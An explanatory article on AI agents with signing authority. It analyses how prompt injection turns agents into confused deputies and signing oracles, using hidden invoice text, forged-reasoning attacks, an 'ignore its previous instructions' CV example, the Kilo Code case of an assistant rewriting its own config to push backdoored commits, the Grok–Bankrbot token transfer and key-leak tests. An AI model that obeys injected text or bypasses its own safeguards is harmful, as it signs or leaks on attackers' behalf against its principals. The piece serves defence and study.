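# AI agents that hold signing keys: confused deputies and signing oracles

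## What a signature proves, and what a confused deputy is

A digital signature is a short piece of data that a computer produces from a message and a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message and that the private key produced it. Software publishers sign updates, programmers sign changes to shared code, and many payment systems accept a signature as an order to move money.

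AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action, have also begun to sign things. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes agents that sign code commits, certify documents and attest software releases for the people who run them. The same agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. If a stranger plants an instruction in that text and the agent follows it, the agent may sign a message the stranger chose. The signature passes every check, even though the private key never leaves its storage.

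The cryptographic definition of forgery and the operating-system failure that Norm Hardy named the confused deputy each describe part of this problem. Both predate language models by decades, and each fits the agent case only partly. Here, the *principal* is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose key it uses to sign. The *signer* is the component that holds the private key and returns signatures. It may be the agent's own process, a separate service or a hardware device.

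### Signing and verifying

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the digital signature, in which each user publishes one key and keeps the other secret. In the Oxford lecture slides *Introduction to Cryptology*, Pintore (2020) defines a signature scheme as three algorithms.

- KeyGen(n) takes a security parameter n, which governs the strength of the scheme, and returns a public key PK and its matching secret key SK.
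- Sign(SK, m) takes the secret key and a message m and returns a signature σ.
- Verify(PK, m, σ) returns 1 if σ is a valid signature on m under that public key, and 0 otherwise.

A signature that Sign produces must pass Verify, except with negligible probability. For long messages, the signer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the message, and signs that. If nobody can find two messages with the same hash, this is as secure as signing the whole message.

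Pintore gives the example of a software update that the company signs and each customer's machine verifies before installing. He says a valid signature ensures that the owner of the public key sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way. He adds that signers cannot later deny having signed, which cryptographers call non-repudiation.

Verify takes only a public key, a message and a signature, though, so it can't check who proposed the message, whether a person read it, or what the key's owner wanted. Strictly, a result of 1 supports only the claim that Sign ran on m with the right secret key. Concluding that the owner sent the message requires an assumption about how the owner uses the key. That assumption is fairly safe for a person who types a command each time she wants to sign something.

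### Agents, tools and injected text

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, the host, turns some of that text into actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes a cycle in which the host gives the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured call to one of the tools, and the host executes the call and returns the result to the model, where it may influence the next call. A tool can be a database query, a command-line program, a mail account or a payment interface. It can also be a signing function, which takes some content and returns a signature on it.

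Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the cycle as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here f is the model, aₜ the action at step t, p the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ the agent's stored memory. The running example is a cooking assistant that has to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The user's request is in p and the text of a recipe blog is in Tr, but the model conditions on all of these inputs together, so words from the blog can shift the probability of the next action just as the user's words can.

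Prompt injection exploits this. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as an instruction, though the recruiter supplied it as data.

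Older systems have also mistaken data for commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to old telephone networks, where control signals shared a channel with voices, so a caller could whistle commands at the switch. A new signalling system later moved the commands to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. David C argues that present language models have no equivalent place to put untrusted text, because they only predict the next token (word fragment) in a sequence.

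Developers label text with tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give each source a different weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well these labels work. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then removed the true tags from a conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it in user tags. The classifier still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average score of 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user text.

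The same team turned this into an attack on an agent that was summarising a web page and had access to a file of secrets. A plain hidden command to upload the file succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most models and in 26% on one. When the hidden text also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, success rose to 56–70%. In a companion test on harmful chat requests, rewording the forged reasoning neutrally while keeping its argument cut success from 61% to 10%. All the models came from OpenAI's 2025 range, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer ones. The mechanism is the more durable finding, because attackers can control the style of their text but not its tags. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

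The single stream is a design choice, and researchers are trying alternatives. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) compares a model that receives the system prompt, the user's input and its own response as separate streams with one trained on the same data in a single stream. Separating the streams lowered the success rate of injections on nearly every benchmark. This is encouraging, and it is evidence against treating David C's pessimism as permanently true of all models, but a lower success rate is not a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives.

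Siu and colleagues count an instruction in outside content as indirect prompt injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes instructions the user wants the agent to follow, such as a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F.

The second condition causes a problem when the agent handles payments. In another of their examples, the user asks for ingredients and the recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876". They count following this instruction as a violation because only the user may choose the card, but they grant that the purchase serves the task. Under their formal definition, an outside instruction is allowed whenever the action serves the task, so this example would not be a violation. An attacker who wants a signature could exploit this gap by changing the account number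 on an invoice that the principal asked the agent to pay.

### The forgery game

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme by a game between an attacker and an honest challenger. The version used today goes back to *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988). In Pintore's notation, the game is as follows.

1. The challenger runs KeyGen, gives PK to the attacker and keeps SK.
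2. The attacker sends messages of its own choice and receives a valid signature on each. As A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering's *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* stresses, it need not send them all at once, so it can pick each message in the light of the earlier answers. Q is the set of all messages it has sent.
3. The attacker outputs a message m∗ and a signature σ∗. It wins if Verify(PK, m∗, σ∗) = 1 and m∗ ∉ Q.

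The scheme is secure if Pr[A wins] ≤ negl(n) for every efficient attacker A, where negl(n) shrinks faster than any inverse power of n.

Whatever answers the requests in step 2 is a *signing oracle*, meaning that it returns valid signatures on messages chosen by someone without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker access to one because they had in mind a notary public, who must sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand and wants to do so without weakening her key. The condition m∗ ∉ Q is necessary because otherwise the attacker could win every time by requesting a signature on m∗ and returning it. They state explicitly that obtaining a valid signature from the real signer is not forgery, just as it is not forgery to pass around an authentic handwritten one.

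Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and its principal tells it to settle this week's invoices. One invoice comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction, which the agent follows by calling its signing tool on the message m = "pay 9,000 euros to account X". The signer computes σ = Sign(SK, m). In the terms of the game, the attacker has made a query through the agent, so m ∈ Q. The bank runs Verify(PK, m, σ), gets 1 and pays. The attacker has not won the game, because he has not produced a signature on anything outside Q. The theorem about the scheme therefore still holds, even though the company has lost the money.

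Goldwasser and colleagues rank the ways to break a signature scheme by severity, from computing the secret key down to existential forgery, in which the attacker gets a signature on at least one new message but can't control which. They note that existential forgery may be only a minor nuisance because the message could be nonsense. The attacker with the invoice gets a signature on a sentence he wrote himself, which is more useful to him, but the ranking doesn't include this kind of attack.

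The guarantee still limits the attacker here. He cannot alter the amount in the message he obtained, and he can make no more signatures once the agent stops signing for him. Someone who had copied the key could sign a message with a different amount and keep signing without the agent. But a single signature may be all the attacker wants, and the game doesn't define which messages should be signed, so whoever runs the signer has to decide. A notary can safely sign other people's documents because nobody takes her stamp as agreement with them, whereas a bank takes a signed payment order as the customer's wish.

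### Hardy's compiler

Programs that use their authority for the wrong party are an old problem in operating systems. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold shared time on its computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file name fixed in the compiler. To let it write there, the team gave it a permission called *home files license*, which allowed a program to write files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

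A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had home files license and opened it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse names in SYSX either, since someone with legitimate access might want output there. A special check for BILL would miss every other sensitive file and would need revising whenever someone added one. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct, but it became wrong when the team granted the license, although nobody had changed it. Meanwhile the operating system's rules for opening a file had grown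 to include fourteen *and*s and *or*s.

He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its home files license. It was supposed to use the license to write its statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which authority a request relied on, and the operating system accepted any request that either one justified. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats" and specify which authority it was using. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and there were kinds of authority besides access to files.

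Hardy thought it was a sign of poor design that one mechanism told the compiler which file to write and another, unconnected one determined whether it could. The user supplied only a file name, which carried no right to write to the file, so the system silently used the compiler's own permission.

### Capabilities, and a key that signs anything

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for his output file. Users could pass only capabilities they held, so someone who knew the name (SYSX)BILL but had no right to the file could not direct the compiler's output there.

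Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, supplied the vocabulary that security engineers still use. *Ambient authority* is authority that its user exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors without keys, which open by themselves when a worthy person walks up. Unix file permissions work like this, because a program that asks to open a file presents no credential, and the request either succeeds or fails. They call the property that would have protected the billing file *no designation without authority*, meaning that pointing at a resource always conveys the right to it. A conventional access list cannot have that property, because it stores permissions with the resource and leaves programs to refer to the resource by name.

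This remedy is now popular for agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* holds that ruling out confused deputies requires combining designation and authorisation. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) goes further, claiming that its framework, Skillware, eliminates the vulnerability by replacing ambient authority with capabilities and least privilege (giving each program only the rights its job needs). In its sample attack, an outsider emails the agent an instruction, disguised as a system override, to export all confidential executive mail. An agent with no capability for exporting mail cannot obey, even if the email completely fools the model, so the claim is sound for tools that the task does not require.

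Signing keys are a harder test for capabilities. Hardware keystores already refer to keys by opaque handles, which contain no key material and mean nothing outside the current session. Such a handle is close to a capability because it identifies one key and permits signing with it. The agent has to present the handle to sign, so its authority is hardly ambient. The invoice attack still works because the attacker only has to supply a message and never needs to designate a key.

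In Hardy's story, the attacker's input chose which file the compiler wrote to. The debugging output was harmless text that did damage only because of where it was written. Once the compiler could write only to files the user himself had the right to write, nobody needed to inspect the output. When an agent is tricked into signing something, it still uses the right key, and the damage comes entirely from the content it signs.

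The analogy works if the resource is defined more strictly. Signing "pay the caterer 200 euros" and signing "transfer the company's domain name" have very different consequences, but a handle to an unrestricted key grants the power to sign both, along with every other message. A capability in Hardy's spirit would have to designate the message, or at least a narrow class of messages, as single-purpose keys try to do. An injected request to sign anything else would then fail, much as a request to overwrite BILL would have failed.

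This version of the remedy works for agents, but somebody has to decide in advance which messages the agent may sign, and people often use agents so that they don't have to write the messages themselves. An attacker can also influence which capability the agent uses. Hardy's compiler had fixed code for each of its two jobs, so once it held two capabilities, no user's input could affect which one it used for the statistics. A model that holds two capabilities chooses between them based on everything in its context, including the attacker's paragraph, so requiring it to select its authority does little good.

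David C describes a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out in an online discussion and that comes closer to what Hardy wanted: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A stranger has no right to sign for the company, so an agent processing a stranger's email can't use the signing tool. The rule would stop the invoice attack, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job, which is to read strangers' invoices and then sign payments. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doesn't expect the problem to be solved, so he recommends fixed, non-model limits on what the system can do, which would reduce the damage from a successful injection. For a key that signs any message, his position is more defensible, and "eliminates" is too strong a word.

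### Two senses of "confused deputy"

Writers on agents use Hardy's term for two different failures. Siu and colleagues reserve it for cases where a user borrows the agent's rights. In their notation R is the set of permissions, and a confused deputy attack occurs when (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent acts on the target at the user's request. For example, an employee who has logged in properly but has no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show her everyone's salaries. The agent does have access, and it runs the query. This is quite close to Hardy's case, in which a genuine customer lacked the right to one file. The signing equivalent would be a junior buyer who gets the purchasing agent to sign an order above her own limit.

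In the other usage, the user is authorized to do what the agent does, and the attack comes from a third party's text. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the threat as injected content that manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Surapani and colleagues describe untrusted content that borrows the human user's authority. Siu and colleagues would classify the same event as indirect prompt injection.

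The two failures need different defences. When the employee asks for the salaries, the host can check her permissions instead of the agent's, and the query fails. That check doesn't stop the poisoned invoice, because the finance director who started the task may sign payments and the agent may sign them on her behalf. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data after reading a web page, explains that in the traditional problem it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, while in the agent's case it is unclear what the principal intended. An access-control system records who may do what, but usually not what the finance director meant by "settle this week's invoices".

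There is also some disagreement about which component is the deputy. Sambrook and Sovio apply the term to the keystore, which has full authority to sign and grants any request that arrives through a valid session. By analogy with Tymshare, though, the keystore looks more like the operating system, which applied its rule correctly to the request, and the agent looks more like the compiler that made the request. Under either label, a signer that follows its rules exactly will still sign the attacker's message if the agent requests it. From here on, *confused deputy* means an agent that third-party content has redirected in this way, unless qualified.

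## How injected text ends up under a valid signature

The poisoned invoice's text enters the agent's context, the model forms a request, the request reaches the signer, the signer signs it, and the bank verifies the signature. In *SoK*, a survey of AI agents that trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for attacks of this general kind. They divide such systems into layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, key custody and payment settlement, and ask whether a compromise in one layer can get past another layer's defences and do harm there. For the invoice, the defence at settlement is the bank's signature check.

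At most stages some person or program could notice the attack, but each of them sees only part of it.

### Five stages, from inbox to bank

The invoice arrives as an email attachment, with the instruction in white text on a white page. The company's mail filter checks for viruses and forged senders and finds neither, and an employee who opens the file sees an ordinary invoice. The agent's software extracts the white text along with the rest, so the model reads words that no person in the company has seen. At this point the host program can still trace those words to their source, because its log records which tool returned them.

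The model then outputs a payment call with a payee, an account number and an amount. Nothing in the call shows which sentence prompted it. The host has the user's request, the invoice and the call in one transcript, so a monitoring program there could compare them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which draws on a public competition to attack agents, stresses that users tend to see only the agent's final response, and that an attack can do its damage without leaving a clue there. The agent can report that it has paid the week's invoices, and the finance director has no reason to doubt it.

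When the request reaches the signer, it comes from a logged-in session and contains either the full payment order or only a hash of it. A signer that receives only the hash can't read the amount or the payee, while one that receives the full order could compare the account number with a list of known suppliers, if it has been given one. Neither kind receives the email or the finance director's request unless the designers arranged for it. Each receives a request from an approved program for the usual kind of signature, as did the hardware keystore that Sambrook and Sovio describe.

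Signing is mechanical, and the signature doesn't show where the order came from. Signing is also close to the company's last chance to stop the order. The signer's log may record the time, the key and the hash of what it signed. To trace the payment back to the white line, an investigator also needs the host's transcript and a way to match the two records.

The bank has the valid signature, the order, and the company's payment history, so it can notice that the company has never paid the receiving account before. That check is useful, but it doesn't depend on the signature. The bank doesn't know what the company owes its suppliers or that the account number came from a stranger.

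The host is therefore in the best position to catch the attack, because it has the words, their source and the request. However, the finance director's request doesn't include an account number to compare with.

### Email, where the agent never gets a key

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) lets the owner of a domain, such as a company, vouch for mail sent from it. The company publishes a public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Its mail server or hosted mail provider holds the matching private key and uses it to sign the messages that account holders submit.

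1. It hashes the body of the message.
2. It chooses which header fields to cover. The From line must be one of them.
3. It signs those fields together with the body hash.
4. It adds the signature to the message as a further header, which names the domain and tells the recipient's server where to find the public key.

Suppose the company gives an agent permission to send email and nothing else. The agent has no signing tool, key or key handle. An attacker's email leads it to tell a customer that the company's bank details have changed. The mail server signs this message because it signs everything its account holders send. The customer's server looks up the public key, and the signature verifies.

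In the terms of the forgery game, the attacker chose m and the company's key produced σ, so he had access to a signing oracle. The oracle is the agent and the mail server together. The server alone wouldn't sign for a stranger, since strangers can't log in, and the agent alone can't compute a signature. A security team that lists every program with access to a private key would include the mail server but omit the agent.

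The attacker may prefer that the agent write to him, because one successful injection then gives him a signed, deceptive email that he can resend to thousands of other people. The company's DKIM signature still verifies as long as he doesn't change the parts it covers. It doesn't cover the delivery address that mail servers pass to one another, which is separate from the To line a reader sees. Mail engineers call this kind of resending DKIM replay. The signer can set an expiry time, but the standard doesn't require one.

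The agent's message may be in the company's sent-mail folder, where an employee could find it. The customer sees the right sender, the right domain and perhaps a familiar signature block, and his best check is to telephone the company. DKIM doesn't prove that a particular employee wrote the message. Under RFC 6376 (2011), the owner of the signing domain claims "some responsibility" for the message, and the signer's identity is separate from the purported author's.

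### Signed commits

Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code, stores each version of a project as a commit. A commit is a short record containing a hash of all the files, the hash of the previous commit, the names of the author and committer, the dates and a message. A signature on this record covers the whole state of the project because changing any file would change the hash.

The key is usually on the developer's machine, in a helper program that keeps it unlocked for some time after she types a passphrase. She can also set git to sign every commit automatically. A coding agent that runs in her terminal then gets her signature by committing, much as the email agent gets the domain's signature by sending. Sometimes the key belongs to the hosting platform instead. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits made in its web editor, and it can do the same for bots that commit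 through its API.

Attackers can place instructions for a coding agent in any text it reads while working on a project. Zealynx's *Indirect prompt injection*, a post by a firm that audits blockchain software, describes a 2025 vulnerability in the coding assistant Kilo Code (CVE-2025-11445). Text in a README file, a bug report or a code comment could lead the assistant to edit its own configuration to allow git commands it had blocked. It then committed and pushed backdoored code without asking the user. On a machine with automatic signing, such a commit would have carried the developer's signature. The post doesn't discuss signatures and names no victims, so this is evidence of a possible route rather than of an attack in the wild.

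People have a better chance of noticing the problem here than with the invoice. The developer can compare the old and new files, and so can anyone who reviews the change before the project accepts it. But GitHub also shows the reviewer a "Verified" badge, which means that the commit was signed with a key associated with the account. A reviewer who thinks it means that the developer wrote the code may read the change less carefully.

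### Signed requests to websites and other agents

RFC 9421, a 2024 standard, specifies how to sign an HTTP request, the message a browser or other program sends to a web server. The sender chooses which parts to cover, such as the method, the site's name, the path and certain header fields, arranges them in a fixed format and signs the result. Two extra headers carry the signature and the list of covered parts. The signature covers the body only if the signed headers include a hash of it.

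OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests in this way since 2025 so that websites can tell it apart from other automated visitors. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has promoted a common convention for these signatures, called Web Bot Auth. Visa has also used RFC 9421 as the basis for a scheme that lets shops recognise shopping agents. Mao and colleagues list signed HTTP requests as one of the building blocks of agent payment systems.

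For an agent like OpenAI's, the operator (the company that runs the agent) holds the signing key. The user doesn't have it, and the model doesn't need it. Suppose a user asks the agent to compare hotel prices, and a hostile page gets it to change the delivery address in a shop where she is logged in. The operator's software signs this request like any other. The shop can correctly verify that the request came from the operator's agent, and it sees a valid login for the user. If the shop keeps her past addresses, it could ask her to confirm the change. The operator has the task and the hostile page in its logs, so it could notice that the request has nothing to do with hotels.

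The notion of a principal fits this setting poorly, because the agent acts for the user but signs in the operator's name. A shop may trust the operator to run its agents properly and still know very little about what the user wants.

Signed messages between agents create another problem because the recipient is also a model. If an attacker has redirected agent A, and A sends agent B a signed request, B's host can verify that the message came from A and may pass it to B's model as trustworthy. B might not count as injected under Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection, which requires an unauthenticated source. But B would still be carrying out the attacker's instruction, and the signature would have made that easier.

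### Cryptocurrency transfers and the Bankrbot case

A wallet's private key authorizes a cryptocurrency transfer by signing a transaction that specifies the token, the recipient and the amount. The computers that run the network check the signature before they execute the transfer, but they don't check whether the owner intended it. The key may be stored on the owner's device or with a wallet service. Mao and colleagues also describe agents in which the model controls the private key directly or has delegated signing authority.

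The best-documented case so far involved two agents, Bankr and Grok. Bankr carries out trades and transfers from plain-language instructions, including public posts on X, through an account called Bankrbot. According to its developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people publicly on X.

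On 4 May 2026 Bankrbot reported sending 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructed the attack from the public posts and the transaction record. The attacker posted a message containing Morse code, which Grok reportedly translated into English in a public reply. The translation told Bankrbot to send the tokens and included the tag that triggers it. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's controller and broadcast the transfer on Base, a network built on Ethereum.

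CryptoSlate valued the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time, while *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives a figure of about $150,000. 0xDeployer said 80% of the funds came back.

Grok was the confused deputy. Its posts could control a wallet, and a stranger got it to post a request. As with the email agent, no published account suggests that Grok ever had access to a private key, and it only had to reply to someone. Bankrbot and the wallet software acted as the signer, and under their rule the request was valid because it came from the account that controlled the wallet.

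Anyone on X could have read the Morse code and Grok's reply, although by then there was little time to act. Grok's operator could have checked outgoing posts for commands addressed to a payment bot. Bankrbot could have recognised that the order came from the account of another language model, which repeats what strangers tell it. Its developer, 0xDeployer, told users that an earlier version had a fixed block on replies from Grok, meant to prevent this kind of chain, and that the block didn't make it into the latest rewrite. Zealynx describes the protection as "deliberately turned off", but 0xDeployer's statement supports only an omission. Either way, the case resembles Hardy's compiler, in which safe code became unsafe when somebody changed its surroundings.

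The transfer is recorded on the public ledger, but some other details are uncertain. The attacker deleted the original post, so CryptoSlate couldn't examine it. Accounts also differ about a membership token that expanded what the wallet could do. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* and *Holding Agents Accountable* say the attacker sent it to Grok's wallet, whereas CryptoSlate says he found it there. If he did send it, a stranger could increase the agent's authority just by sending it a token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies almost every step with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

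Two weeks later, on 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. He identified three addresses linked to the attacker that together held $440,000. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone had logged into his account, which would fit a theft of the private keys. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets and create new ones with fresh keys, which would make sense under either explanation. The ledger can't show which is correct, because a transaction signed with a stolen key looks the same as one signed at a deceived agent's request.

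Some bad transfers happen without any attack. After a stranger asked for about $320, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent him all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that reports treated this as an error. As in an attack, the signature was valid but the operator hadn't wanted the transfer.

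### How often injection succeeds

The best current models resist injection far better than their predecessors. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that covered coding, using tools and operating graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

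Developers have an interest in good scores on their own models, so independent tests are more valuable. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had results up to December 2026, reports Gray Swan's own measurements of models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of the tracker's injection results, which the table lists beside the July figures.

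| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | December 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | December 2026 |

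The tracker refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so the July and December figures may not be comparable. Within the December group, the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is large enough that the choice of model matters a great deal for anyone deploying an agent with a signing tool.

Successes probably cluster in certain scenarios, because the measured success rates over 15 attempts are lower than independent attempts would produce. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵, or about 3.0%. The measured figure is 2.0%. For Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 7.2%, against a measured 5.5%. An attacker who has found a weak scenario would therefore do better than the average suggests, and an agent that reads a public inbox gives him more than 15 tries. In November 2024, people paid to try to talk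 an agent called Freysa into releasing its funds. Zealynx reports that 481 attempts failed and the 482nd won about $47,000.

The rates also depend on the setting and on how hard the attacker works. VentureBeat reported that when Gray Swan's Shade tool adapted its attacks to Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The rate without safeguards is 14 times the model's 0.5% on the benchmark. For browser use, The Space Lab reports an attack success rate of 3.70% against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, and no successes in 129 scenarios with them. Those safeguards include a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. This result is encouraging, but it applies to a product with several defences, and a developer who connects the bare model to a signing tool doesn't get all of them.

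Measured success rates also depend on how testers count success. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes some much older models, a language model acting as judge classified 19.6% of attack runs as compromises, while a rule-based check classified 15.4% that way. These tests all count harmful actions rather than signatures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the harms counted in Gray Swan's public competitions include unintended financial transactions, leaked data, deleted data and compromised systems.

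*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gave a crypto wallet to Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku and ran each model through ten tasks, six of which contained an injection. Both ignored a promoted fake trading pool and a spoofed invoice with a false address. Opus also refused to claim a malicious token giveaway or transfer ownership of a contract, and it completed a currency swap without paying a fee that an injected instruction demanded. Haiku declined the whole swap. By its own report, it tried to go along with the giveaway and the ownership transfer, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked the calls.

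Both models did propose a deposit into a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between networks) that the attacker had put in the documentation. In total, Opus followed one of the six injections and Haiku attempted three. Each model ran each task only once, so these counts are weak evidence of how often either model follows injections. The models also knew they were on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. Still, six injections were enough to get a current top model to request a transaction that an attacker had chosen.

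A false address in documentation can look like ordinary information that the task requires, which may be why the bridge attack worked, although the false address on the invoice fooled neither model. Attackers can also leave out instructions entirely. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes shop listings whose claims about a product's availability or pedigree lead a shopping agent, through its own reasoning, to choose a more expensive item and have the purchase signed. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help here, because the listing contains none, and a benchmark that counts obeyed instructions would miss the purchase.

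## Keeping the key out of the agent's reach

The attacker with the invoice obtained one signature through the agent and never saw the company's private key. If the hidden line had instead made the agent email him the key file, he could have signed payment orders on his own computer for as long as the bank accepted the key. Key isolation prevents this second attack by keeping the private key where the agent can't read it and giving the agent only signatures.

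### Stealing a key and misusing it

When a thief signs with a copied key, the owner's systems log nothing, because they take no part in the signing. The thief's signatures work until recipients stop accepting the key. A software publisher can ask the certificate authority, the firm that vouches for its public key, to revoke the certificate. *Code Signing in Adobe AIR*, a guide in Dr. Dobb's, points out that this helps only if the owner knows about the theft. No certificate authority can revoke a cryptocurrency wallet's key. The wallet's address is usually derived from the key, so the owner has to move the funds to a new wallet before the thief takes them.

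If an attacker misuses a key without copying it, the owner can stop him by disconnecting the agent or switching off the signer, and nobody else has to do anything. If the signer keeps a complete log, the owner can also list everything it signed in her name. But any emails or programs the attacker already got signed will still verify after he is cut off.

This difference matters most for keys that sign many things over years, such as a company's software release key, and much less for a wallet that one transfer can empty.

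### Where a key can live

The table lists places to keep the key, roughly from weakest to strongest. In the middle column, the attacker can only plant text for the agent to read. In the right-hand column, the attacker can run code on the agent's machine with administrator rights.

| Where the key is | What a redirected agent can do | What control of the machine yields |
|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | Read the key and send it away, or sign with it | The key |
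| Software vault | Request signatures, or the key itself if its tools can query the vault | The key, once a program has fetched it |
| ssh-agent | Request signatures | The key, from memory |
| Cloud key service | Request signatures that its credential allows | Signatures, until the owner withdraws the credential |
| Hardware module or TPM | Request signatures | Signatures, while control lasts |
| Secure enclave | Request signatures that the enclave's code allows | The same, plus the key if the enclave has a flaw |
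| Key split between machines | Request signatures that the other machines join in making | At most one share, which can't sign alone |

Requesting signatures appears in every row of the middle column.

### Keys in files, and the OpenClaw leak

According to Sambrook and Sovio, most developers who connect agents to signing tools keep the private keys in configuration files, in the SSH folder or in a container's memory. Any tool the agent calls has the same read permissions as the agent, so an agent that can open a project file can usually open the key file too.

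In one test, three models had access to a folder containing a private key, and a planted instruction told them to read the key out. The models revealed the key in 8 of 36 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash revealed it in 6 of its 12 runs and Qwen2.5-72B in none. The system prompt told the models to follow all instructions, so these results are for unusually compliant agents. When the key was in a keystore instead, there was no file to read, so the attack couldn't work on any model.

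The best-known real example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent, originally called Clawdbot, that people run on their own computers. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* notes that it needs full access to the operating system and the command line to be fully functional. On 27 January 2026, Matvey Kukuy, who heads the security company Archestra AI, posted that he had emailed Clawdbot a prompt injection, asked it to check the mail, and received a private key from the machine, all in five minutes. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site that reproduced the post, says it was an OpenSSH key, which people use to log in to servers and can also use to sign commits.

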